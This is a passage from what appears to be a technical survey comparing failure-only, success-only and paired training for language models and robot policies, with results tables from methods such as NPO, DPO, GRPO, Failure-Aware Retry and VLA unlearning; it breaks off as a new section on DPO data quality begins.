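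The main measure was pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 measures ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 also rewards variety, since a model can succeed by trying different approaches. AMC23, like AIME, is a competition set. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
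| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Weighted | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

At pass@1, training on failures alone came within about a point of PPO and GRPO on MATH and AMC23. At pass@256, it matched or beat the starting model on all three sets, while the success-only model fell behind the starting model on all three. The differences at pass@256 are small in absolute terms. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gap between failure-only training's 53.3 and GRPO's 50.0 is one problem.

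On Qwen3-4B, the failure-only model reached a pass@1 of 94.0 on MATH, compared with 93.9 for GRPO. Qwen3-4B already scored 94.5 in its "thinking" mode, which the team switched off for training and testing. Training may therefore have mainly brought out an ability the model already had, though success-only training did not bring it out.

Zhu and colleagues explain the results with a gradient for each token. A failed token with probability p has its logit lowered in proportion to p(1 − p), and every other token's logit rises in proportion to p times its own probability. From this they draw three advantages:

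- Near-certain tokens, such as ordinary grammar, hardly change even when they appear in a wrong answer.
- Probability moves to alternatives that the model already considers plausible.
- Updates stop once the model no longer makes the mistake.

The formula gives the average push over many samples. In the actual training loss, an unlikely failed token that is sampled initially receives a push of 1 − p, which is close to full strength. The factor p enters the average because the token is sampled with probability p.

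Moving probability to plausible alternatives also causes the squeezing effect. Fresh failures are less likely to cause it because they consist mostly of tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and penalizing those tends to spread probability. Consistent with this, the failure-only model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, stayed close to the starting model's, while the success-only model's entropy dropped quickly.

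The exact gradients for successes and failures are equal on average, so the large gap between the two kinds of training must come from practical details. These include the small number of samples per problem, clipping, and reusing each batch for several updates. After the first update, the samples no longer come from the current policy.

Failure-only training also got worse after hundreds of updates, even though its objective has a lower bound. The weighted variant in the table avoided this. It trains on every response but multiplies the reward for correct ones by 0.1. For a model that solves 63% of problems, correct responses then make up about 15% of the total weight, within the range that worked best for TOPR. A few positive examples may therefore be enough to stabilize training.

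### Replications on other models and tasks

*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) argues that failure-only training works mainly when a model is already strong at the task. The paper tests Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, and then with training on only the failures or only the successes. The tasks included SynLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, and Operation, a set of questions about newly defined mathematical operations.

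| Model and task | Before training | Both | Failures only | Successes only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 68.7 | 70.3 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 1.5 | 24.8 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 36.9 | 35.7 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 67.2 | 69.2 |

On SynLogic, where both models almost always failed at first, training on failures alone produced no improvement. The difference in noise may explain this, since when successes are rare, one success contains far more information than another failure. Ruling out one wrong answer also helps little when most of the alternatives are wrong too.

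One of Llama's results doesn't fit Wu and colleagues' account. They classify the model as weak at mathematics, yet failure-only training raised its score by 4.4 points, slightly more than success-only training did. Qwen could complete 40% of the MATH500 problems word for word from the first 80% of the text, so memorization could have inflated its results. But neither model could do this on Operation, where Llama still improved from failures alone.

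Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) were more critical of failure-only training in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Of their three models, only Qwen2.5-7B-Math matched DAPO when trained on failures alone, and only on pass@32. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the reward fluctuated without steady progress and the output eventually became garbled. Failure-only training damaged the performance of the third, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

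*Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports good results from that same distilled model and a smaller version of it. The table gives pass@1 scores averaged over many runs. "Other tests" is the average of four benchmarks that differ from the training data.

| Training | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, other tests | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, other tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
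| None | 28.8 | 41.3 | 55.3 | 59.8 |
| Both | 36.4 | 44.9 | 54.4 | 64.7 |
| Failures only | 35.0 | 46.1 | 54.9 | 64.7 |
| Successes only | 34.0 | 44.1 | 49.2 | 61.3 |

Part of the disagreement may come from how the failures were weighted. Zhu and colleagues gave every failure the same weight. Mu and colleagues calculated GRPO's usual weights from all the responses to a problem, then removed the successes. If a fraction s of the responses were correct, each failure has a weight of √(s/(1 − s)), which is 2.65 when seven out of eight are correct, 0.38 when one is, and zero when none are. The successes therefore still influenced training by giving more weight to failures on problems that the model could usually solve.

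The age of the samples could also matter. Zhu and colleagues split each batch into four updates, while Tang and colleagues split each into 16, so the later updates in Tang's setup used failures from a more outdated policy. Nobody has varied these two choices separately to find out which causes the damage.

Tang and colleagues found that the weighted variant beat DAPO by about one point on average on all three models, including the two that failure-only training had harmed or failed to improve. They also found that penalizing a model's confident mistakes more heavily raised its entropy, while penalizing already unlikely tokens more heavily lowered it. Both entropy changes agree with the softmax calculations for likely and unlikely failures.

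### Plausible failures

Failures from another model can still be useful if they are convincing. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write coherent mathematical reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. They rewarded wrong answers and added bonuses for reasoning that other models judged to look sound. They then used these solutions as the rejected responses in DPO, with the target model's own correct solutions as the preferred ones.

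The target models had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The extra DPO stage raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score across seven benchmarks by 2.03 points. Of the methods compared for using failures, it was the only one that improved on reinforcement learning for all three target models. Using ordinary wrong answers from rejection sampling did not do so consistently.

The result fits the idea that training benefits most from mistakes the policy might make. However, Di and colleagues selected failures by how convincing they looked to judges, not by how likely the target model was to produce them. They also paired every failure with a correct solution, so the experiment does not show whether plausible failures would make failure-only training more stable.

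## Failure actions in robot and control policies

A robot often gets a single label for an episode of several hundred actions, and most of those actions are harmless even if the episode fails. Suppose a gripper reaches correctly towards a can and then knocks it over. A failure-only loss on the whole episode makes both the reach and the knock less likely.

On-policy training can correct this, given enough samples. If the choice of action in a state doesn't affect the outcome, episodes fail equally often after each action, and the pushes against them cancel on average. But the cancellation requires many visits to the same state. A robot rarely receives exactly the same camera image twice, and a single failed episode contains only one action for each state. Repeated training on that episode pushes the policy away from every action in it, good or bad.

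### Choosing which actions to blame

One solution is to treat the last few actions before a person had to step in as failures. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* with vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A person watches the robot and takes over when it gets into difficulty, and the ten actions before each takeover count as failures.

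A fixed number of steps will sometimes be wrong, so *FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the operator decide where the mistake began. The robot rewinds to that point, and the operator restores the scene and demonstrates the correct movement. The rewound segment and the demonstration form a pair that starts from the same state.

Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *FAR*, automate the attribution with a value function V(s), which estimates the total future reward from state s. Their method, Failure-Aware Retry, scores each planned chunk of eight actions by the change in value:

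V(state after the chunk) − V(state before the chunk)

It then blames the 10% of chunks with the lowest scores in the failed episode.

In the team's real-robot data, the reward is −0.1 for each step before completion and 3 for the step that completes the task. Future rewards count for 1% less with each step. If the robot needs n more steps before the completing one, the value is 13 × 0.99ⁿ − 10. Eight steps of normal progress, from n = 20 to n = 12, raise the value from 0.63 to 1.52. If the gripper instead knocks the can away and n rises to 60, the value falls to −2.89.

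These figures depend on an accurate value function. In the retry experiments, the value function was trained only on successful demonstrations, so its estimates are probably least reliable in the unfamiliar states that follow a mistake. Hao and colleagues use a training method that limits overestimates in such states. The 10% rule also selects the same share of every failed episode, regardless of how many actions caused the failure.

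### Denoising error in place of the log-ratio

A failure-only loss also needs the probability of the blamed action, which is hard to calculate for many robot policies. A diffusion policy starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a chunk of actions remains. Many paths can lead to the same chunk, so calculating its probability would mean adding up the probabilities of all those paths.

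The usual substitute comes from the way these policies learn. Training adds a known sample of noise to a demonstrated chunk, and the network predicts that noise. Let ℓ(a) be the average squared error of this prediction for chunk a. The error tends to be low for chunks that the policy is likely to produce, so −ℓ(a) can stand in for log π(a|s). The log-ratio then becomes, up to a scaling factor,

ℓ_ref(a) − ℓ_π(a)

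Wu, Zhang and colleagues use this version for flow policies, which also turn noise into actions but predict a velocity instead of the noise.

Hao and colleagues leave out the reference policy. If a⁺ is the preferred chunk and a⁻ the blamed one, their loss for a pair is

−log σ( β[ℓ(a⁻) − ℓ(a⁺)] )

Leaving out the reference changes the weight of each pair's gradient but not its direction, because the reference errors are constants. Every pair starts with the same weight when the loss includes a reference, but without one the starting weight depends on how difficult each chunk is to denoise. The loss also no longer measures how far training has moved the policy. In a failure-only loss shaped like NPO, the gradient would therefore shrink once the error on the failure was large in absolute terms, even if training had barely changed that error.

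The weight may also barely fade. Hao and colleagues set β to 0.1, so a difference of 1 between the two errors lowers a pair's weight only from 0.50 to 0.475. If the code averages the error over all the numbers in a chunk, a network that has learned nothing has an error of about 1. In that case, the main limit on how far the policy moves is the small number of gradient steps. The team found that too many steps made performance worse.

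At the highest noise levels, raising the denoising error on a failed chunk damages the network's ability to produce any action, a side effect that lowering a single token's probability does not have. Almost nothing of the original chunk is left at these levels, so the network receives practically the same input for a failure as for a good action. Training on pairs largely cancels this damage by also lowering the error on the preferred chunk, but a failure-only loss has no term that does this.

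### Failure-Aware Retry

Hao and colleagues tested their method on nine simulated tasks, including lifting a block and opening a door. Each policy learned from 3 to 100 demonstrations. After a failure, the arm returned to its starting position, but the objects stayed where they were, and the robot could make up to five attempts.

Before each retry, the method samples 64 alternatives to every blamed chunk. It discards those that are too close to the failure or very far from it, and keeps the eight with the highest estimated value as preferred actions. It then takes ten gradient steps on the resulting pairs, which takes about 1.5 to 3 seconds. During the retry, it adds random noise to some actions.

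Across the six tasks from the ManiSkill and RoboSuite benchmarks, the success rate was 47.0% with a single attempt, 59.1% with plain retries and 63.4% with the full method, so most of the gain came from retrying. On three real-robot tasks, with up to three attempts each, the full method raised the success rate by an average of 11.7 percentage points over a single attempt.

The team also trained on only one side of each pair. The table below shows average success rates, in percent, across five tasks, one of them with two amounts of demonstration data. It separates runs with and without noise during retries because the noise helps by itself.

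| Method | Average, no noise | Average, noise | Door, no noise | Door, noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 54.0 | – | 46.7 | – |
| Retries without an update | 68.3 | 72.0 | 80.7 | 86.7 |
| Updates on pairs | 72.8 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 86.7 |
| Updates on failures only | 60.2 | 61.3 | 50.7 | 44.0 |
| Updates on preferred actions only | 70.6 | 72.9 | 88.0 | 81.3 |

Training on failures alone was worse than not training at all, by 8 points without noise and 11 points with it. The damage was severe on the door task, where failure-only training had a success rate of 44.0%, no better than the 46.7% for a single attempt. The first attempt counts towards the result and takes place before any update, so the updated policy practically never opened the door on a retry. Results on this task varied widely between random seeds, with a standard deviation of 22 points for failure-only training,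 but the drop was about twice that. On the shortest task, pulling a cube to a target, failure-only updates did no harm.

Hao and colleagues explain that a policy trained only to avoid its previous actions quickly loses the structure it learned from demonstrations. They don't give the formula for the failure-only version. Removing the preferred chunk from the pair loss would leave −log σ(βℓ(a⁻)), which resembles NPO without a reference policy. Maximizing ℓ(a⁻) directly would correspond to the linear loss. The experiment therefore can't show how NPO with a reference policy would perform on the same failures.

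The evidence that failures helped is weak. Training on pairs beat training on preferred actions alone by about two points, which is within the variation between seeds.

In one test, preferred actions prevented most of the damage even though the team sampled them directly from the policy, without the distance limits or the value function. The success rate with noise was 72.3%, almost the same as without an update. The policy's own samples seem to have worked mainly as an anchor, much like the self-generated responses that Duan and colleagues used for language models.

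Attribution mattered less than having preferred actions:

| Blamed actions | Average, no noise | Average, noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 10% with the largest drops in value | 72.8 | 74.9 |
| All drops beyond a fixed threshold | 70.7 | 73.0 |
| The whole episode | 69.7 | 72.0 |

With noise, blaming the whole episode gave the same average as retrying without an update. But every blamed chunk here had preferred alternatives, which limit the harm from blaming a good action. Blaming the wrong actions would probably do more harm in failure-only training, which has no such alternatives.

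The value function can also flag mistakes too readily. When Hao and colleagues used drops in value to detect failures during an attempt instead of afterwards, average success fell to 56.2%. The robot kept returning to earlier states when continuing might have worked.

### The effect of an anchor

Abdolmaleki and colleagues got a much better result from failures in the robot-stacking experiment mentioned earlier. They trained a value function on all 140,000 episodes, which came from an earlier reinforcement-learning run. In the 40,000 labelled episodes, they accepted actions whose estimated value was above average for their state and rejected the others. As in Failure-Aware Retry, they rejected individual actions rather than whole episodes.

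They then compared combinations of three terms. The first, cloning, imitates all 140,000 episodes, the second imitates the accepted actions, and the third pushes the policy away from the rejected ones.

| Training | Average reward |
| --- | --- |
| Cloning | 24 |
| Accepted actions | 27 |
| Cloning and accepted actions | 26 |
| Cloning and rejected actions | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

Cloning copied the many bad episodes, and there were too few accepted actions to learn from those alone. Adding the rejected actions to cloning tripled the reward. Abdolmaleki and colleagues built the dataset to make this effect strong and say it may be weaker in more natural settings.

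The combination that scored 77 learns from good behaviour even though it uses no labelled successes. The earlier run had trained to convergence, so its later episodes probably contain many successes, which the cloning term imitates without needing labels. The failure-only updates in Failure-Aware Retry had no term that rewarded keeping any other behaviour, which is the most likely reason for the opposite results. The experiments also differ in scale, though, since one updates a policy for ten steps on a few chunks and the other trains it on 40,000 labelled episodes.

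Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested anchors more directly by adding them to DPO one at a time. Their single task required a two-armed robot to pack cosmetics, with the objects either in positions covered by the demonstrations or in new ones. Cloning here means imitating the preferred actions.

| Training | Success, familiar positions (%) | Success, new positions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 13 | 5 |
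| Cloning | 90 | 75 |
| DPO and cloning | 87 | 70 |
| DPO and regularizer | 88 | 81 |
| DPO, cloning and regularizer | 94 | 91 |

Plain DPO nearly destroyed the policy, even though its loss included a reference policy and paired every failed action with a preferred one. The preferred actions became far less likely than under the reference. Adding a cloning term prevented the collapse, but the result was slightly worse than cloning alone, so training against the failures still did harm. The cloning term kept the preferred actions likely, but nothing limited how far the loss lowered the probability of the failed ones.

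The regularizer fixes this by applying the restraint that Guo and colleagues found in the DPO loss to the preferred and failed actions separately, so that each surrogate log-ratio is penalized for moving far from zero. With the regularizer, training on failed actions improved on behavior cloning, especially in new positions.

The same regularizer could give a failure-only loss a stopping point. Adding it to NPO would double the restraint that NPO already contains. Training would then stop when the failure's scaled log-ratio reached −log 3, or about −1.10, which matches the log 3 in the earlier calculation for DPO. Wu, Zhang and colleagues didn't test this version, and it still wouldn't determine which actions gain the probability that the failure loses.

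### Failure data for vision-language-action models

Some VLA models don't need a surrogate. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, divides each movement into numbered bins and predicts the bins as tokens, so developers can calculate log-ratios the same way they do for text.

Action tokens differ from text tokens in that neighbouring bins represent nearly the same movement. A loss that makes one bin unlikely may just move the probability to the next one, and the robot will repeat its mistake. Xia and colleagues therefore decode the tokens and measure the distance between the failed movement and the one that the policy now predicts. They give a higher weight to failures that the policy would still closely repeat. NPO's weight W also shrinks as the policy moves away from a failure, but it depends on the change in the failed action's probability, not on the distance between movements.

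Apart from this weighting, their loss is similar to KTO. Each training batch is half expert actions, a quarter human corrections and a quarter failures. They tested it with OpenVLA on four simulated tasks.

| Training | Average success (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Starting model | 40.5 |
| Cloning of demonstrations and interventions | 39.0 |
| DPO with artificial failures | 37.0 |
| KTO | 43.5 |
| KTO with weighting by distance | 48.0 |

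DPO needs a failed action to pair with each good one, so Xia and colleagues created failures by adding random noise to actions predicted by the starting model. They attribute DPO's poor result to these artificial failures, which don't expose the policy to its real mistakes. This explanation agrees with Di and colleagues' finding that convincing wrong solutions are more useful than ordinary wrong ones. But DPO and KTO also use different losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the failures' source.

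In *VLA-Forget*, Ranjan and Polyzou (2026) applied NPO itself to robot models. They chose specific behaviours for OpenVLA to forget, such as unsafe actions or grasping the wrong object, and gave each method the same sets of examples to forget and retain. Their own method, also called VLA-Forget, combines gradient ascent with several anchor terms and updates only selected layers. The table gives results on recordings from real robots and on PushT, a simulated pushing task.

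| Method | Task success, real-robot data (%) | Safety violations, real-robot data (%) | Task success, PushT (%) | Safety violations, PushT (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | 40 | 5 | 22 | 3 |
| NPO | 74 | 8 | 65 | 7 |
| VLA-Forget | 78 | 5 | 69 | 4 |

As in language models, NPO preserved far more of the policy's abilities than gradient ascent did, but removed slightly less of the unwanted behaviour. Some of the unwanted behaviour returned after 4-bit quantization, which raised NPO's rate of safety violations on the real-robot data from 8% to 13%. VLA-Forget's task success fell from 78% to 64% without the terms that preserve retained behaviour, which is further evidence that an anchor is important.

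These results show that NPO can work on a robot model's action tokens, but Ranjan and Polyzou selected the behaviours in advance. Learning from a robot's own failed attempts is harder because of the attribution problem. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) comes closer to that case by treating recurring failures as knowledge to unlearn. Its method is meant to change the model's parameters permanently, so that the robot doesn't need a correction each time it acts.

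### Using failures without an unlimited push

Another option is to leave the policy's training alone and use failures when it chooses an action. Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Forward*, train two action generators on top of one shared vision-language model. One imitates successful episodes and the other imitates failed ones. At each denoising step, the robot uses

(success prediction) − (guidance strength) × (failure prediction)

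The guidance strength is α(1 − c), where α is a constant and c is the cosine similarity of the two generators' predictions. If they predict the same direction, c is 1 and the failures have no effect. The method therefore doesn't need labels for which actions caused a failure. Successful and failed episodes usually begin with the same reach towards an object, so the robot can still make that movement, and the guidance grows only where the episodes diverge.

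Both generators learn by ordinary imitation, so no part of the training has an unbounded loss. A developer can also reduce the guidance strength, α, without retraining. Setting α too high still hurts performance. On a task of stacking two cubes, success fell from 84.7% with α at 1 to 76.0% with α at 5, which is about the same as without guidance.

When a real robot had to pick up a cube, guidance raised its success rate from 50% to 92% over 50 trials with the same trained model. This is good evidence that the failure generator helps, though it comes from only one simple task. The method also needs successful episodes for the other generator.

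Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, also train agents away from failed actions, but tie each failure to a specific goal, such as a location to reach. If an agent sets out for B and ends up at C, an existing technique called relabelling treats the episode as a successful example of reaching C. Their method also uses the episode as an example of a poor way to reach B.

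The network predicts the probability that an action will lead to a given goal, and the agent picks the action with the highest prediction. For the original goal, training moves this prediction towards a similarity score between B and where the agent ended up. A separate network learns the score by contrasting pairs of states, treating states a few steps apart in the same episode as similar and states far apart or from different episodes as dissimilar. The method therefore needs no reward or hand-written measure of distance. It also gives earlier actions less weight, on the assumption that they affected the result less.

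In this method, training on negative feedback has a finite optimum, because the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the similarity score. Unlike in a softmax policy, the predictions for different actions don't have to add up to 1, so lowering one doesn't automatically raise the others.

Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues trained agents on relabelled goals, the original goals, or both, in a navigation task with an obstacle. Agents trained only on relabelled goals got stuck, because every failure counted as success at a different goal. Agents trained only on the original goals improved slowly, and those trained on both did best. Training on the original goals isn't strictly failure-only, because an agent that reaches its goal gets a high similarity score and learns from that too. When agents trained on both, relabelled goals contributed most of the loss at first, and the original goals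 contributed a growing share as the agents improved.

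## Language models trained on failures, successes or pairs

Good responses usually cost more to collect than labels on bad ones, and how much they add to training a language model on bad responses alone depends mostly on their quality. Adding unreliable good responses to a failure-only loss may improve the model almost not at all, while using better good responses can improve it more than using better examples of failure.

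### A safety dataset with unreliable positives

In 2024, Duan and colleagues compared several ways of training Alpaca-7B, a chat model from 2023, to be less harmful. All of them used the same set of about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of response pairs that people had labelled for safety. A reward model scored harmfulness (lower is better), and GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the original Alpaca's.

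| Training | Failures | Positives | Harmfulness | Win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 1.36 | – |
| Gradient ascent | Human-labelled | – | 1.21 | 20 |
| NPO-type loss | Human-labelled | – | −0.91 | 34 |
| Imitation | – | Human-labelled | −0.35 | 35 |
| DPO | Human-labelled | Human-labelled | −1.02 | 32 |
| DPO | Human-labelled | Self-generated | −2.97 | 52 |
| D2O | Human-labelled | Self-generated | −4.27 | 62 |

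(A win rate below 50% doesn't mean that a model got worse, because many comparisons were ties. For one variant with a win rate of 22%, GPT-4 rated 80% of the answers as at least as good as Alpaca's.)

The failure-only loss almost matched DPO, even though DPO also had a human-preferred response for every failure. Their helpfulness scores were also close, at −13.5 and −13.4, both below the original model's −11.9. Gradient ascent hardly changed the model, but Duan and colleagues had balanced it with ordinary training on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, so this is weak evidence about gradient ascent alone.

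They explain DPO's poor result by the low quality of the human positives. In 47% of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, both responses were unsafe, so DPO often raised the probability of a response that was only less bad. Only 37% of the pairs contrasted a safe response with an unsafe one.

The second DPO run supports this explanation. It kept the human-labelled failures but replaced the human positives with the model's own samples, and harmfulness fell from −1.02 to −2.97, though having 11 times as many positives may also have helped. The poor quality of the human positives weakened the first run, and replacing them worked much better than removing them.

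D2O's success also depended on instructions added to the prompts when the model generated its samples. Without them, D2O's harmfulness score was 1.09, close to the untrained model's and much worse than the failure-only loss's. Samples that Alpaca generated without the instructions kept the model near its old, partly harmful behaviour.

In an appendix ablation, Duan and colleagues trained on failures alone with the linear log-ratio loss for the first 200 steps, then brought back the positive term with freshly sampled responses. At their batch size of 32, those 200 steps cover almost half the prompts. Adding positives late did not make up for leaving them out at the start. The final harmfulness score was −0.54 and the win rate 32%, compared with −4.27 and 62% for D2O. They suspect that removing the positives damaged the loss's ability to model rewards. Another possibility is that the linear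 loss had already damaged the model that generated the later samples.

Better positive examples mainly improved helpfulness. On Phi-3-mini, a newer model that had already been trained with DPO, Duan and colleagues added self-corrected responses that GPT-4o had filtered for quality. D2O's harmfulness score barely changed, from −15.13 to −15.35, but helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78.

### Training on successes alone

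Training on successes alone provides a baseline for judging what failures add. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that imitating successes perfectly produces a policy, called the success-conditioned policy, that succeeds at least as often as the reference. For a single decision, the relative gain in the success rate equals the variance of the actions' success probabilities divided by the square of their average.

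Imitating successes may change the policy too little. In Russo's example, one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%, and the reference policy chooses each half the time. Imitating the successes raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%, an increase that is 1% of the possible gain.

Repeating the process with fresh data eventually solves this. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that it converges to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy can take. But convergence can be slow, and in Russo's example the better action would need about 230 rounds to reach a probability of 0.99.

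### When contrast beats success-only training

Sarangi and Sinha (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, examine what happens when training also contrasts successes with failures. They analyse two losses. Each takes a success y⁺ and a failure y⁻ for the same prompt, and each includes imitation of the successes with a weight κ:

Hinge on probabilities: E[ max(0, δ + log π(y⁻|x) − log π(y⁺|x)) ] − κ · E[ log π(y⁺|x) ]

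Hinge on log-ratios: E[ max(0, δ + r⁻ − r⁺) ] − κ · E[ log π(y⁺|x) ]

The first hinge comes from SLiC-HF. The second becomes zero once training has multiplied the ratio of the success's probability to the failure's by e^δ.

In a noisy version of the running example, A, B and C succeed 60%, 20% and 90% of the time. The last row of the table uses δ = 4 and κ = 5, for which both losses have the same optimum.

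| Policy | A | B | C | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.550 |
| Successes only | 0.764 | 0.073 | 0.164 | 0.620 |
| Successes and contrast | 0.792 | 0.016 | 0.192 | 0.651 |

With such a large margin, the hinge never switches off. If q is the distribution of successes and f that of failures, the optimum is

π = q + (q − f)/κ

as long as this leaves no action with a negative probability. Contrast therefore takes the policy further than success-only training does, in the direction away from the failures. Sarangi and Sinha prove that for single decisions, both losses beat success-only training when δ and κ are large enough. The only exception is when all the actions that can succeed are equally likely to do so.

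That exception includes any task where each response always succeeds or always fails, such as a maths problem with an automatic checker. Perfect imitation of successes already gives a 100% success rate on these tasks, so contrast with failures can't improve on it. Any benefit from failures must then come from factors the theory leaves out, such as limited data and parameters shared between responses.

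### Why the reference policy belongs in the hinge

With a small margin, the hinge on probabilities can make a good policy worse. Suppose the better of two actions succeeds 80% of the time and the other 50%, and the reference already chooses the better one with probability 0.9. Because outcomes are noisy, some pairs show the worse action succeeding and the better one failing. Once the policy prefers the better action by more than the margin, the correct pairs have zero gradient, so only the misleading pairs still change the policy, and they move it toward the worse action. The table shows the optimum for each loss, with κ = 0 for the hinges.

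| Training | Probability of the better action | Success rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.900 | 77.0 |
| Successes only | 0.935 | 78.1 |
| Hinge on probabilities, δ = 1 | 0.731 | 71.9 |
| Hinge on log-ratios, δ = 1 | 0.961 | 78.8 |
| Hinge on log-ratios, δ = 0.2 | 0.917 | 77.5 |

The hinge on log-ratios avoids this problem because every log-ratio starts at zero, so the reference policy's existing preference doesn't use up the margin. Sarangi and Sinha prove that the hinge's optimum is no worse than the reference policy for any δ and κ, even in tasks with several steps. The optimum can still be worse than success-only training if the margin is too small, as in the last row.

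For single decisions, the hinge on log-ratios does at least as well as the hinge without the reference if the reference gives better actions higher probabilities. If the reference ranks the actions the wrong way round, the hinge without it does at least as well, because log-ratios preserve the wrong ranking.

The advantage over success-only training can also disappear when a task has several steps. In one counterexample, the policy can take a first action that succeeds 90% of the time or an alternative that leads to a second state. One action in the second state always succeeds, but the reference policy chooses it only 10% of the time. The alternative therefore looks bad in the reference policy's results, and contrast with a large margin makes the policy choose it less often than success-only training does. But imitating successes also teaches the policy the right action in the second state,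 and the alternative would then always succeed. Sarangi and Sinha add another starting state so that success-only training does better at every finite δ and κ.

They tested the losses on a search task in which a small language model writes phrases that identify relevant passages. A separate model scored the passages. Training started from either an early or a final checkpoint of the small model.

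| Training | Average reward, early checkpoint | Average reward, final checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.530 | 0.631 |
| Successes only | 0.647 | 0.695 |
| DPO | 0.490 | 0.651 |
| DPO and imitation | 0.527 | 0.657 |
| Hinge on probabilities | 0.683 | 0.720 |
| Hinge on log-ratios | 0.684 | 0.723 |

Training on successes alone gave at least 70% of the improvement that the hinge losses gave. The comparison somewhat favours the hinge losses, because the table reports the best of 45 settings for each.

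### What the theory implies for failures alone

Sarangi and Sinha's results cover pairs, and both of their losses need successes. But the formula for the optimum implies that failure-only training can also move the policy away from the failures along the line from f to q. This requires only f and the reference policy, because the reference is a mixture of its successes and its failures. The linear log-ratio loss with a forward KL penalty moves the policy in this way. In the three-action example, its optimum at λ = 1.85 is exactly the policy that successes and contrast produced above, with a success rate of 0.651.

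Successes aren't necessary in principle for a single noisy decision, but in practice they make training safer. In this example, the failure-only loss has no optimum if λ is below 1.78, whereas the hinge losses always have one if κ is positive, because the hinge can switch off. When the failure-only loss does have an optimum, that optimum is never worse than the reference policy, and raising λ only makes the improvement smaller. If a developer is unsure of the failure rate, a λ that is too high is therefore safer than one that is too low.

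The multi-step counterexample also applies to training on failures alone. An early action can have a high failure rate only because the old policy made mistakes later, and training on a fixed set of failures will keep penalizing that action after the policy has stopped making those mistakes.

### The "via negativa" argument

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues for negative training on more general grounds. The title uses the writer Nassim Taleb's term for improving something by removing what is harmful. According to Cheng, what makes one response better than another depends on who is asking and why, and the criteria affect one another, so no finite set of comparisons can capture them. A model trained on comparisons may instead learn a shortcut, such as agreeing with the user. Prohibitions don't depend on one another and are easier to check. For example, a response either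 contradicts itself or doesn't. Each new prohibition can only rule out more responses, and Cheng claims that after enough of them, any response that remains is roughly acceptable.

This position paper has no experiments, and its argument assumes that errors are finite in number and can be listed, and that they can be labelled clearly. Cheng's examples are categories of error, such as factual errors and safety violations, but a failure-only loss trains on individual responses. A question with one correct answer can have an unlimited number of wrong ones, and the model has to generalize from the few in the dataset. Likelihood displacement can make good responses less likely too. The labels are also not always clear-cut. In Duan and colleagues' data, a toxicity classifier flagged only 47% of the responses that people had labelled unsafe.

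A long list of prohibitions also doesn't guarantee a useful answer, because a model that refuses every request breaks none of Cheng's example rules. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive examples, and limits the claim to safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency.

The other premise is that pretraining has already made good responses likely. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and training removes a wrong answer that had a 10% probability. If the other answers keep their relative proportions, accuracy rises to 67%. If the model was right only 1% of the time, the same removal raises accuracy to 1.1%. This fits the earlier result on logic puzzles, where models that almost always failed learned nothing from failures alone.

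Cheng cites D2O and KTO as evidence for negative training, but KTO also learns from desirable responses, and D2O did little to reduce harmfulness without its instructed samples. The best support comes from negative-only reinforcement on mathematics, which used newly sampled failures from models that could already solve many of the problems.

A program that detects wrong answers also identifies the right ones with no extra work. So even if prohibitions are easier to specify than preferences, it doesn't follow that training should use only failures.

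### The quality of preferred responses in DPO

The strongest evidence for putting effort into positive examples comes from *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025). Pan, Cai and colleagues collected five responses to each of about 42,000 UltraFeedback prompts and used a reward model to rank each set of responses from best to worst. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, varying either the preferred or the rejected response. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the starting model scored 12.7%.

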